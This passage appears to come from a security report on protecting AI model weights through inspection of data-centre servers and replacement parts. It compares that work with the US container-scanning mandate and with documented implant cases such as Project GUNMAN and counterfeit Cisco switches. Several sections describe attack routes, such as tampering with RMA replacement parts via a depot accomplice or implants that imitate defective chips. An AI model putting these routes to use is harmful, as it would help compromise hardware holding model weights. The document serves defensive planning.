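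Google sends fewer than 10% of the chips it removes back to the vendor for detailed analysis, choosing those that look most worth investigating. The vendor finds no fault in 36% of these, and another 7% are damaged in transit. That leaves only 57% in which the vendor can confirm a fault, or fewer than 57 of every 1,000 chips removed.

Mitra and colleagues measured how often defective AI chips produced wrong results during training and found a median of about one error per 1,100 hours of checking, or one every six weeks. A saboteur's implant that corrupted results at that rate would look like an ordinary defective chip. The operator would replace the chip and send it away, possibly to the people who planted the implant.

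Ordinary testing is also a poor way to clear a new part. In one large group of Google servers, several days of testing after installation found only 12% of the machines that turned out to contain defective chips, and the rest were found in service. If tests designed to find faults miss most of them at this stage, a part that passes could easily contain an implant designed to avoid detection.

The buyer can take apart failed parts cheaply. Destroying a working server costs $300,000, but a dead network card is worth little beyond its warranty claim, which the buyer may lose by keeping the card. In the first years, most failed parts are from the original delivery, so they are a rough sample of it. If an attacker had altered 1% of the network cards, taking apart about 300 failed ones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered card. The sample favors parts that break, so it isn't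 random, but the attacker can't easily keep altered parts out of it.

### How a replacement part reaches the server

Under a typical return merchandise authorization (RMA), the operator reports the fault, the maker approves the claim and a replacement comes by courier. There are several variants, and each puts the part in different hands:

- With advance replacement, the maker ships a part from a regional depot before it receives the failed one. This is the fastest option, and the operator never sees its own part again.
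- The replacement may be refurbished, meaning that another customer returned it and a workshop repaired or retested it. Its history includes the other customer's building. A part in which the vendor found no trouble could also end up in this stock.
- In a repair-and-return arrangement, the operator's own board goes to a workshop and comes back.
- A visiting technician may bring the part and install it the same day, often with a laptop that connects to the server's management port.

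Operators often cannot tell before a repair which part is at fault. In *From ASIC to Fleet*, automated diagnosis identified the right cause in 49% of the repairs involving Meta's card and 31% of those involving the vendor's. Where technicians tried taking the card out and putting it back, this solved 63% of cases for Meta's card and 39% for the vendor's. Requiring technicians to try this before ordering a part would reduce the number of unknown parts coming in.

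The RMA route suits targeted implantation because the claim lists the customer and often the server's serial number. The attacker needs to alter one small part, and the recipient is unlikely to notice small differences because they expect a new serial number and perhaps a newer board revision. If 50 of the 12,500 servers store the model weights and 10% of servers need a part each year, those 50 will need about five parts a year. An accomplice at the depot who knows their serial numbers would wait about ten weeks for a chance to tamper with one of those parts.

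The buyer can break this link by ordering parts in bulk for its own store and choosing one at random for each repair. An altered part would then have a 0.4% chance of ending up in one of those 50 servers. Bulk ordering is impractical for parts that the maker supplies only against a specific claim, but the buyer can still put the part it receives into the store and take out another for the repair.

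An attacker might also cause a failure in order to send in a replacement. For optical links, the operator could check whether the usual warning signs preceded the failure. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Baidu that predicts failures from link measurements, repair tickets and RMA inspection reports. In a ten-week trial, it reduced failures by more than 60%. A module that fails without warning in such a network is worth inspecting more closely. This check doesn't work for GPUs, because Lablup found that many GPU failures showed no clear sign until they happened.

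Co-packaged optics will change what hardware comes in for inspection. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) points out that the optical parts can't be replaced separately, because they are built into the same package as the switching chip. The paper also cites Meta data showing that links using these optics run about five times as long between failures. Inspectors would have fewer parts to check, but a failed optical part could mean exchanging a whole switch.

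### Independent repair of Nvidia GPUs in China

The Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair Nvidia GPUs without Nvidia's involvement. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell or service these GPUs there. One company repaired up to 500 GPUs a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each, and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair 200 a month. Their work included diagnosing faults on circuit boards and in GPU memory, and replacing broken components.

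A repair like this leaves many of the marks that an inspector looks for as signs of tampering, such as fresh solder and components from a different batch. Comparing repaired boards with a clean reference would flag almost all of them, and the inspector could not easily tell an honest replacement from a hostile one. The owner also has to trust the workshop's source of spare components.

Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces faulty GPUs under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's sources. The sources also said a GPU typically runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Operators who keep GPUs beyond the warranty may therefore face a similar choice between sending a faulty one to an independent workshop and scrapping it. If they choose the workshop, they should ask for photographs of every repair and a list of the components replaced.

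### Cloudborne and reclaimed servers

A server can come back altered even if nobody has touched its hardware. Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, which pass from one customer to the next. In *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), the security company Eclypsium tested whether a customer could leave something behind on such a server, and called the weakness it found Cloudborne.

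The researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer service and noted its serial numbers. They changed a single bit in a comment in the BMC firmware, a harmless change that was easy to recognize. They also added an administrator account to the BMC, then returned the server. After renting several more servers under another account, they got the same machine again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware, and the BMC's logs and main password were unchanged.

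IBM rated the problem low severity, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10 because a BMC can access the server's memory and send data out over the network. After the disclosure, IBM began rewriting the firmware of every BMC before reuse, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component*.

If an AI company rents its cluster, earlier users may have had this kind of access to any of the servers. Workshop staff may have had the same access to a server that comes back from repair. IBM's process checked for leftover accounts but missed the firmware underneath, so a buyer's procedure has to start at the lowest layer.

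### Checking a part before it goes back into service

The following procedure works for a replacement part and, with small changes, for a repaired server.

1. **Quarantine.** Staff put the sealed package on a locked shelf and record who delivered it. They first power the part on in a test machine with no connection to the cluster.
2. **Identity.** An inspector compares the serial number with the RMA documents and with a list the maker has sent separately, because anyone who opened the box could have replaced the papers inside. If the part has a cryptographic key, the test machine sends it a random number to sign. A forger can copy a label but can't produce the signature without the key.
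3. **Attestation.** The inspector attests the part's firmware and saves a copy of it. This has to come before the next step, which would erase the evidence.
4. **Rewriting.** The inspector installs firmware from a trusted source, preferably by connecting directly to the memory chip. Altered firmware could otherwise accept the update and quietly keep running the old version.
5. **Comparison.** For a returned board, the inspector compares new photographs with those taken before it left. For a replacement, the reference is an inspected part of the same model and revision.
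6. **X-ray.** This is for parts with their own processor, such as BMC modules and network cards, and for anything that raised a question earlier.
7. **Release.** A second person, who did not carry out the checks, reviews the record and approves the part. Only then does it receive the passwords and keys it needs to join the cluster.

Google has automated part of the last step. Each of its machines has credentials that prove its identity to the others, and a hardware root of trust unlocks them only if the machine has started with approved firmware. So a returned server with unapproved firmware can't join the others, even if a technician plugs it in in a hurry.

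Many devices store two copies of their firmware, so the inspector has to check and rewrite both. *From ASIC to Fleet* describes a harmless version of this problem at Meta. Monitoring reported only the active copy, so engineers couldn't see whether a correction had reached the standby copy. An attacker could store malicious firmware in an unmonitored standby copy, and it would start running after the next update.

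Untampered parts will also often fail the attestation step because their firmware is out of date. Meta's regular maintenance takes about 60 days to bring new network card firmware to 90% of its servers, and it skips machines that share a chassis with one under repair. Parts from a depot may have even older firmware. The inspector therefore needs the manufacturer's reference values for past versions, so that an outdated part doesn't trigger an investigation.

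A fault in the same Meta card shows why network cards are worth X-raying. The card's firmware occasionally wrote data to the wrong place in the server's memory, which silently corrupted a storage service. Engineers took two to three weeks to confirm that the card was the cause and reproduce the fault. An attacker could alter a card to corrupt memory deliberately, or to read memory that contains model weights. A server's IOMMU can restrict which memory a device reaches, but Meta had configured it to let the card bypass this restriction for many workloads. Enforcing the restriction for newly installed cards would limit the damage from an implant that the inspection missed, though it might reduce speed.

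### Platform certificates

Checking each part's identity by hand is slow in a server with dozens of parts. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a NIST guide also known as SP 1800-34, demonstrates an automatic method. The maker creates a signed record of the components in each device and ties the record to that device's identity. The customer verifies the signature and compares the record with the components the device reports. The guide covers this check on delivery and while the device is in use.

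The record is usually a platform certificate. It lists components by maker, model and serial number, and refers to a key in a security chip on the motherboard, so nobody can pass off one server's certificate as another's. If a thief swapped a drive during shipping, the new drive's serial number would not match the list.

An honest repair causes the same mismatch. The standard solution is a delta certificate, a signed supplement that records which component was removed and which replaced it. The maker, the repair company or the buyer's own staff could issue it. If the repair company issues it, the buyer relies on the party whose work it wants to check. It is better for the buyer to sign the certificate at the release step, after its own inspection. Each exchange needs its own certificate, so a fleet with 1,250 exchanges a year needs 1,250.

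Keeping such records current takes discipline. In Lablup's cluster, staff replaced some hardware without renewing the GPU licenses, which left the affected servers out of use for hours. The operators solved this by switching to licenses not tied to particular machines. If missing certificates caused similar delays, managers would be tempted to switch off the check.

The method also has technical gaps. Many components report a serial number stored in their memory, so an attacker can copy the old number into a new part. Like attestation, the method misses an implant that only taps a wire. It also misses a chip swapped on a genuine component's board, because the component's serial number is still correct. Boyens and colleagues built their demonstration with laptops, ordinary servers and storage drives from makers such as Dell, HPE and Seagate. An eight-GPU server has more parts with their own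 firmware, and the certificate covers only the parts the maker lists.

### Never taking a part back

A stricter policy is to refuse to take back any part that has left the site. The operator then destroys failed components or gives them up, and accepts only new replacements. This is already common for drives, because makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives and the data on them.

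The policy costs little for small parts. If 1% of servers needed a new BMC module each year and a module cost $500, a five-year supply of 625 would cost about $310,000. The buyer could order the modules with the cluster, inspect them together and store them under seal. An attacker would then have to act before anyone knew which servers would fail.

Giving up whole servers is much more expensive. If 125 servers a year needed off-site repair, giving them up would cost $37.5 million at their original price. Examining each one on its return, even at $20,000 per server, would cost $2.5 million. The operator could avoid both costs by having the servers repaired in a room on its own premises, with one of its staff watching the technician.

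A ban on returned parts also doesn't remove the risk from replacements, which come from outside too. With advance replacement, the operator doesn't get its own part back anyway. A returned board may even be easier to check than a new one, since the operator has photographs of that board. The ban therefore makes most sense for cheap parts with a lot of control over the server, if the buyer inspects the new ones just as carefully.

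## The US mandate to scan every inbound shipping container

The best-documented attempt to inspect everything is a US law on shipping containers. In 2007, Congress banned sea containers from entering the country unless they had been scanned at a foreign port. The ban was due to start in July 2012 and is still law, but the government has never enforced it.

Congress wanted to stop terrorists from hiding a nuclear weapon in one of the roughly ten million containers that reached US ports each year. Like a server buyer, it feared a single bad unit among many good ones and had no known cases to learn from.

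### From a trial to a deadline

Congress began with a trial at three foreign ports, ordered by two laws from October 2006, one of them the SAFE Port Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, every US-bound container at those ports had to pass through a radiation detector and an imaging machine. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would then judge whether the system raised few enough false alarms, worked at overseas ports, fitted in with existing systems, kept trade flowing and flagged suspicious cargo automatically. The system would be used more widely only if it met these criteria.

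The 9/11 Commission Act of August 2007 reversed this order by setting a deadline of July 1, 2012, and making failure of the tests grounds for delay. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security may postpone the deadline by two years at a time after certifying that at least two of six conditions exist: the scanners are not for sale, raise too many false alarms, can't operate at overseas ports, don't work with existing systems, would significantly slow trade, or can't automatically flag suspicious cargo. The law doesn't say who should do the scanning or pay for it.

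Congress set the deadline two months before the first port in the trial had scanned a container.

### What happened at the ports

Seven ports agreed to take part, and five had started scanning by the time of the US Government Accountability Office's audit, *Supply Chain Security* (2009). The table shows the results up to May 2009.

| Port | Containers sent to the US, fiscal 2008 | Average share imaged |
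|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |

The radiation detectors covered almost the same shares, with a low of 54% among the three small ports. At these rates, the five ports together would image about 250,000 containers a year, or 13% of their US traffic and 2.5% of all containers bound for the United States. Most of the containers scanned in Hong Kong and Busan were ones US customs officers had already flagged as high-risk under an older program.

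Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals for about 16 months, and neither side renewed the arrangement when it expired. Hong Kong's officials told GAO that they saw no benefit to their own security and that equipping every terminal would be unfeasible. Busan offered one of its eight terminals. Singapore pulled out before scanning began, and Salalah in Oman postponed it indefinitely. The United States had by then spent $21.6 million on Singapore and Salalah, more than a fifth of the program's total cost of $97 million.

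Scanning a container took three to five minutes, plus another five to ten if an officer had to identify a radiation source by hand. Getting the container to the scanner was much harder. About half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers, 87% of Singapore's and 99% of Salalah's arrived on one ship and left on another, so they never passed through a gate where a scanner could stand. At Southampton, containers that came by rail had to be moved onto trucks for scanning, at about $60 each. The terminal operator paid for this under an arrangement that ended after six months.

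Drivers and port workers worried about radiation from the imaging machines, so Hong Kong and Busan made scanning voluntary. Rain at Southampton broke a radiation detector and reduced scanning for two weeks, and heat in Pakistan also caused breakdowns. Some trucks drove through too fast for a clear image, and one image left out a third of the container. The share of containers scanned therefore overstates the share properly checked.

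The program also disrupted an inspection scheme that already worked. British customs officers at Southampton had sat next to their American colleagues and shared information. After six months they withdrew from the scanning program because it kept them from their own duties, such as looking for drugs. The Americans then found it harder to get suspicious containers opened.

### One extension after another

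By 2009, DHS had no plan for meeting the deadline and intended to extend it for every port at once. Officials had considered surveying each port individually, which would have taken about two weeks per port. One team would have needed 23 years to survey all 611 ports that shipped to the United States, but 30 teams could have finished in less than a year.

Secretary Janet Napolitano announced the first extension in May 2012. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reports that she cited harm to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*, the next secretary, Jeh Johnson, renewed the extension in May 2014 and called full compliance "highly improbable". A third extension in 2016 moved the deadline to 2018.

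Congress has neither repealed the rule nor forced DHS to carry it out. In October 2018, it ordered DHS to invite proposals for better scanners at least every five years until the rule is fully implemented. The mandate was still in a version of the U.S. Code updated during the Congress that began in 2025. Each extension can last only two years, so postponing the rule without a gap since 2018 would have required five more extensions, in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The last would run to July 2028, 16 years after the original deadline.

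### What full scanning would cost

In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of laws for Congress, compared five options in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. Customs was then imaging about 5% of containers, at a cost of $1.3 billion over ten years.

| Option | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Scan everything at all 453 foreign ports that load US-bound ships | $22 to $32 billion |
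| Scan everything at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12 to $22 billion |
| Image everything at all 74 US container ports | $4 to $8 billion more than now |
| Image everything at the 32 busiest US ports | $4 to $7 billion more than now |
| Image 10% at US ports | $1 to $2 billion more than now |

The first option works out to $150 to $220 per container. Much of this would pay for idle equipment. Customs had earlier told GAO that worldwide scanning would need about 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each. With 9.8 million containers a year divided among them, each lane would scan 13 a day, which would take about an hour.

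Scanning at the smallest ports is the worst value. The 332 ports that the second option leaves out load only 3% of the containers, but including them adds about $10 billion to the cost. That works out to roughly $2,500 per container they ship, assuming CBO's 2.5% annual traffic growth. Imaging at US ports, where the traffic comes together, would cost about $30 to $60 per additional container.

If a container isn't scanned until it reaches a US port, a bomb inside could explode there first. Studies cited by GAO put the damage from such an attack at between $58 billion and $1 trillion. By Deming's rule, for overseas scanning of every container to pay for itself, the chance of an attack in ten years would have to be 2% to 3% at the higher damage figure, or 36% to 53% at the lower one. This calculation favors the mandate, because it assumes that scanning would stop every such attack and that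 the existing checks would stop none.

### Choosing which containers to image

Instead of scanning every container, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses a computer program to give each shipment a risk score. The program compares intelligence with the cargo list that ocean carriers send 24 hours before loading and with details that importers add, such as the shipper's address and the destination. CBP calls this step screening, so by its own definition it screens every container, although it images only a few.

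Officers then image the containers with high scores, along with some chosen at random. In 2022, CBP was selecting containers for inspection at 61 foreign ports, which handled 72% of US-bound cargo, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022). CBP inspects most of the other containers it selects after they arrive in the US. A CBP official said in 2016 that the agency imaged 3.7% of containers, and about 1% before they left the foreign port, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it’s time to inspect all inbound*.

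Radiation detection is the only check applied to nearly every container. About 99% pass between detectors as they leave a US port, which is practical because the trucks carrying them have to go through the gate anyway. The detectors can miss a source inside heavy shielding, so the law also requires an image that could show the shielding. Attestation is similar in that it can cover every machine in a server fleet but can't detect every threat.

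Companies can also earn lighter inspection by letting CBP review their security. The pandemic stopped reviewers from traveling, and by the end of 2020, 4,779 reviews were overdue. Firms still waiting for their first review kept their benefits. A server buyer should let a supplier's trusted status expire if nobody has visited the factory recently.

CBP has a target of inspecting all high-risk cargo, but GAO found in 2025 that the agency had not clearly defined "high-risk". Physics Today's *US misses deadline for scanning of imported cargo* (2012) put high-risk containers at less than half a percent of the total, while CBO put them at about 5% in 2016. An agency can always meet a target like CBP's by calling fewer containers high-risk. A server buyer who promises to open every critical machine should therefore list those machines by serial number.

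### The case for the mandate

The law's supporters, including Edward Markey, a congressman who helped write it, argued that DHS had never made a good-faith effort to carry it out. "We're not just missing the boat, we could be missing the bomb," Markey said, according to Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014*. In 2010, he and two colleagues demanded a port-by-port list of the obstacles, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010).

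GAO's audit partly supports them. DHS had not done the feasibility study that the 2006 law required, nor had it compared the costs and benefits of full scanning with other methods. In January 2009, four international terminal operators offered DHS a plan to buy and run scanners for containers arriving by truck and recover the cost through fees. They expected to install the equipment in about 18 months. CBP objected that terminal operators want to move containers quickly and might not examine the scan results properly.

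Representative Janice Hahn, whose district included a major port, argued in 2016 that suitable technology already existed and that vendors would not invest in anything better while DHS kept dismissing the idea. Todd Owen of CBP replied that every X-ray machine still needed a person to spot suspicious objects in the image. A system being tested in Boston at the time was meant to automate this, but it could handle only about 20 containers an hour.

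Most foreign governments and shipping companies opposed the mandate. World Customs Organization members unanimously warned in 2008 that it would harm trade. European officials said they might demand the same scans of American exports, which CBO estimated could roughly double the total cost. On security, critics mainly argued that scanning everything takes staff away from the most suspicious containers.

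That argument depends on how well the risk scores work, which is hard to establish. No one has found a nuclear weapon in a container, so CBP can't check whether its program would give one a high score. GAO had also criticized CBP for not analyzing whether changes to its targeting rules made them more effective. The critics were probably right that scanning everything overseas was impractical, but DHS did too little to find out how much more scanning was possible. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Senator Tom Coburn accepted that scanning 100% might not be viable but wanted something better than the 2% to 4% scanned at the time. CBO's option of imaging 10% at US ports would have been a modest step in that direction.

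### Scanning at land borders

A newer mandate has also been difficult to carry out, even though it involves no foreign ports. The *Securing America's Ports Act* (2020) called for a plan to scan every car, truck and freight train that enters the country by land, and Congress set 2027 as the target. CBP needs 434 large scanners for this. In February 2025, according to GAO, 52 of the new systems were fully working and CBP had yet to buy 281. CBP's plan also left out passenger cars at nine crossings on the Mexican border, including three of the busiest.

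Scanners also break down. CBP wants each one to be available 95% of the time, but GAO found that just over half met this target in fiscal 2024 and that average availability was 90%. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report* recounts that 166 of 361 large scanners on the Mexican border were out of service at some point between 2019 and 2023, some for up to 344 days. A server buyer with three X-ray stations, each available 90% of the time, would have all three working on 73% of days, so it needs spare capacity or a laboratory that can take the overflow.

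Volume is not the main obstacle to scanning every inbound container. CBP scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026).

### Why air cargo went better

The 2007 law also required the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to have all cargo on passenger planes screened by August 2010. Screening here means a physical check for explosives by X-ray, chemical test, dog or hand search. TSA met the deadline for flights from US airports and extended full screening to inbound international flights in December 2012.

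TSA managed this largely by certifying manufacturers, warehouses and freight companies to screen goods before packing them. Airlines receive much of their cargo in large wrapped pallets, which they would have to take apart to screen. The certified companies must keep the cargo sealed and under control until the airline takes it. The airlines screen whatever arrives unscreened.

This spreads the work over many sites and puts the check where the goods are easiest to reach, which for servers is the integrator's assembly line. But the integrator, like the terminal operators that CBP turned down, wants to ship on time and may inspect less carefully as a result.

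The buyer can catch ordinary corner-cutting by repeating a small random sample of the integrator's inspections, because widespread neglect is much easier to detect than a rare implant. If the integrator has skipped one server in ten and the buyer can recognize a skipped one, 29 repeat inspections have a 95% chance of including at least one. This would not expose an integrator that honestly inspected every server except the one it had tampered with, so the buyer's own staff should still inspect the most valuable machines.

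### How far the comparison holds

Full inspection is more realistic for servers than for containers for three reasons. A large cluster has 12,500 servers, compared with 12 million containers. The servers come from a few integrators, while the containers come from hundreds of ports. And the buyer can write inspection into the purchase contract, while CBP can only refuse to let a container sail or ask a foreign government to open it. But a buyer with inspectors at a foreign factory still depends on the host country. US customs officers left Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2021, and visa restrictions kept CBP from replacing them.

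Shippers fought container scanning even though a $200 scan would add only 0.4% to the cost of a container with $50,000 of goods in it. A $2,000 inspection would add 0.7% to the price of a $300,000 server, but that small share doesn't by itself show that buyers would accept it. The important difference is that a server buyer pays to protect its own model, whereas foreign ports and shippers would have borne much of the trouble of protecting American cities.

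The mandate required scanning overseas because a bomb could go off on arrival. A server buyer can safely wait to inspect machines until they are in its own warehouse, because an implant can't steal model weights from a server that has never held any. Waiting gives the buyer the equivalent of CBO's cheaper options, and all the hardware comes to one place.

An implant is much harder to find than a nuclear weapon, however. A nuclear weapon is large, dense and radioactive, so a three-minute scan may be enough to raise suspicion about a container. An implant has none of these properties, so a buyer could achieve the 100% coverage that CBP did not and still miss it.

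The pilot's three small ports had little or no ship-to-ship cargo, so their high scanning rates were a poor guide to what Hong Kong could achieve. A buyer should therefore test its inspection procedure first on the hardware that is hardest to inspect, such as a liquid-cooled rack, and during a busy delivery week. It should also trace how everything reaches the cluster, because switches and spare parts sent straight to the data hall would bypass an inspection room at the main loading dock, much as containers moving between ships bypassed the port gates.

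Cooperation will last longer if the people doing the work benefit from it. Customs officers in Honduras used the scans to look for drugs and wanted to continue, while Hong Kong saw no benefit and stopped. An integrator may be more willing to host inspectors who also report loose connectors, wrong parts and poor solder joints.

A buyer can also score servers by risk, using its delivery records in place of cargo lists. A crate that arrived late, changed carriers or has a damaged seal deserves closer inspection. Suppose a buyer can inspect 500 of 12,500 servers. It uses half of these inspections on the 250 servers with the most suspicious deliveries and half on a random sample of the rest. If a lone tampered server has a 30% chance of being among the suspicious ones, a perfect check catches it 31% of the time, compared with 4% for a purely random sample. If the warning signs are meaningless,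 the chance is still 4%. It falls to 2% only if the attacker knows the signs and avoids them all, so the buyer has good reason to keep them secret.

Finally, the buyer should decide in advance what happens if full inspection proves too slow. The container law allowed only full scanning or a two-year postponement, and DHS chose postponement each time. A contract could instead set a minimum that no manager may waive to meet an opening date, such as inspecting a random 10% of ordinary servers and every machine that will store model weights.

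## Documented cases in which inspection found or missed tampering

Searches for hardware implants offer some known cases to learn from, unlike searches for nuclear weapons in shipping containers. Inspectors have found implants in typewriters and fuel pumps, including some that earlier inspections had missed.

### Project GUNMAN

In August 1983, the US National Security Agency (NSA) learned that an allied country had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. According to the website Crypto Museum, the ally was France and the bug was in a teleprinter. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's own history of the case, describes how President Reagan approved a secret plan in February 1984, code-named GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States.

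The NSA flew in about ten tons of equipment and took out about eleven. The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often didn't match the machines. The embassy needed 250 IBM electric typewriters, but the NSA could obtain only 50, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive areas and left the others in use.

Back in the United States, about 25 people examined each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the X-rays with those of an identical item known to be clean. They started with cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. On July 23, 1984, a technician working alone in the evening noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. The technician X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning, colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, because some typewriters had memory that could explain the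 extra circuits. The technician later attributed the find to luck, because it would have been easy to miss after looking at so many X-rays.

The implant sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text out by radio in short bursts. Six of the 44 typewriters returned to the United States contained one. The NSA then trained other inspectors to recognize the implant, and they found seven more in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. The oldest had been in use for about eight years.

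The Soviets had bugged 13 of about 250 typewriters in Moscow. Of those the NSA took from sensitive areas, 14% were bugged, compared with about 3% of the rest, which suggests that the Soviets targeted the most valuable offices. Nobody could confirm this, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and the FBI could not establish where each machine had been.

By the sampling formula, X-raying a random 51 of the 250 typewriters would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one bug, but only if the X-rays covered the parts where a bug would show. In 1978, when four bugged typewriters had already reached Moscow, a technician X-rayed only the motor, the switch and a nearby component of embassy typewriters, assuming that any bug would draw on the typewriter's electricity supply. Maneki explains that the implants ran on batteries at the time, so these parts were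 unchanged. By Maneki's dates, however, one mains-powered implant had arrived in November 1977, so the technician may have missed that machine or overlooked its altered switch.

The later switch to mains power gave the implants a supply that never ran out, but it also added the coil that exposed them. The Soviets had more success with turning the implants off by remote control when inspectors visited and transmitting close to the frequencies of their own television stations. A skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, and this probably happened while Soviet customs held the typewriters.

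To protect the replacements from the same tampering, NSA staff X-rayed every item before shipping and took it apart to record how it looked. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, fastened the wrapping with microscopically marked staples, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened a door. They found no sign of interference. Light sensors could supplement the seals and factory photographs suggested earlier for servers in transit.

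### Network equipment intercepted in transit

The NSA has also tampered with hardware in transit. In 2014, journalists published an internal newsletter article by the head of one of its units, NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers bound for foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. Such implants connect back to the NSA over the network and give it remote access. The article ranks these operations among the unit's most productive.

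In one case, a beacon first made contact several months after the NSA had installed it. A buyer who watched a new machine's network traffic for a week would have seen nothing unusual.

The article gives no count of intercepted or altered machines. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* adds that the article identifies no specific Cisco products or implant techniques, so customers had little to search for. The public learned of the operation from a leak, and no buyer is known to have found one of these implants by inspection.

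Cisco responded by sending some equipment to false addresses to make targeting harder, according to Schneier (2015) in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. This is a version of the undisclosed destination discussed earlier, and it protects only buyers whose real address the attacker can't learn some other way.

### The disputed Supermicro chips

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro server boards. *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018) reports that Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources and alleged that about 30 US companies were affected. According to Bloomberg, Amazon found the chips while considering buying a smaller company, Elemental, and Apple found them separately.

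Apple (2018) denied ever finding a malicious chip in a server. It said that about 2,000 Supermicro servers were in question, not 7,000, and that it was under no order to keep quiet. The only incident it could recall was an infected software driver on one laboratory server in 2016. Amazon and Supermicro also denied Bloomberg's story. The Department of Homeland Security disputed it and the NSA was "befuddled", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*.

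One of the reporters said on television that Apple had made its discovery in "a random spot check of some problematic servers". Apple called this completely untrue. If it had happened, it would be the best evidence that spot checks can find spy chips in servers, although a check of servers with known problems isn't random.

Supermicro hired investigators, identified as the firm Nardello & Co. in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018). In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) reported that the investigators had examined a "representative sample" of boards and found nothing. The sample included the type of board described in the article and boards bought by companies the article mentioned. The letter doesn't give the sample size. If the investigators examined 50 boards and the tests were perfect, finding nothing would rule out, with 95% confidence,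 that more than about 6% of boards were altered. It would be almost no evidence about whether someone had altered a few boards meant for particular customers.

Bloomberg made wider claims in February 2021, reporting that the Department of Defense had found in 2010 that hidden chips were making thousands of its servers send data to China, and that the FBI had begun monitoring a group of Supermicro employees in 2012. One security executive said the Air Force had briefed him on a chip that was part of the board's design. Supermicro (2021) called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm the incident.

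Nobody has published a specimen from either story. If thousands of servers carried the chips, many people would have had a chance to photograph one, and old servers often end up on the second-hand market. The claim of mass compromise therefore looks doubtful. A smaller, targeted operation remains possible but unproven, since it might leave no specimen for outsiders to find.

### Counterfeit Cisco switches

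In late 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on its network switches and some stopped working. While arranging replacements, it learned that it had bought counterfeits. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the security company F-Secure took two of the counterfeits apart and compared them with a genuine switch.

The two switches had small clues on the outside, such as misaligned port numbers in a brighter white. Inside, both lacked a holographic sticker. One had traces of soldering around its main memory chip and an extra component wired to a smaller memory chip. The extra component was on the underside of the board and the top looked normal, so an inspector who photographed only the top would have missed it. The other switch had a chip in an unusual package with its markings removed by laser.

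The genuine switch was a later version of the model, so it was hard to tell whether some differences, such as another brand of memory chip, were signs of forgery or ordinary design changes. A buyer of AI servers would have the same difficulty if the reference unit came from a different production run.

F-Secure also found that the software stored on the first switch was identical to the official release. Janushkevich concluded that the switch very probably altered the software after loading it into memory, so a check of the stored file would have missed the change. The second switch had failed after the upgrade because the new software tested the hardware's authenticity and rejected it. Installing official firmware across a fleet may expose some counterfeits at little cost, although a forger who expects the update can prepare for it.

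F-Secure found no backdoor and was reasonably confident that there was none. The forgers apparently wanted money, but they had bypassed the switch's protection against unapproved software, which would make it easier for a later intruder to stay hidden.

In a much larger case, Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, imported tens of thousands of altered devices with fake Cisco labels from China and Hong Kong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). Many were old models, and the counterfeiters often added components to bypass Cisco's authentication. The devices often failed, and some ended up in hospitals, schools and classified military systems, including ones that support fighter jets.

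Customs officers seized about 180 of Aksoy's shipments between 2014 and 2022. The suppliers responded by splitting deliveries into smaller parcels and sending them on different days, while Aksoy used false delivery addresses. After a seizure, Aksoy often kept ordering from the same supplier. Aksoy's revenue exceeded $100 million, so despite frequent inspection, the loss from each seizure was evidently too small to deter the trade.

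### Pagers, inverters and AI servers

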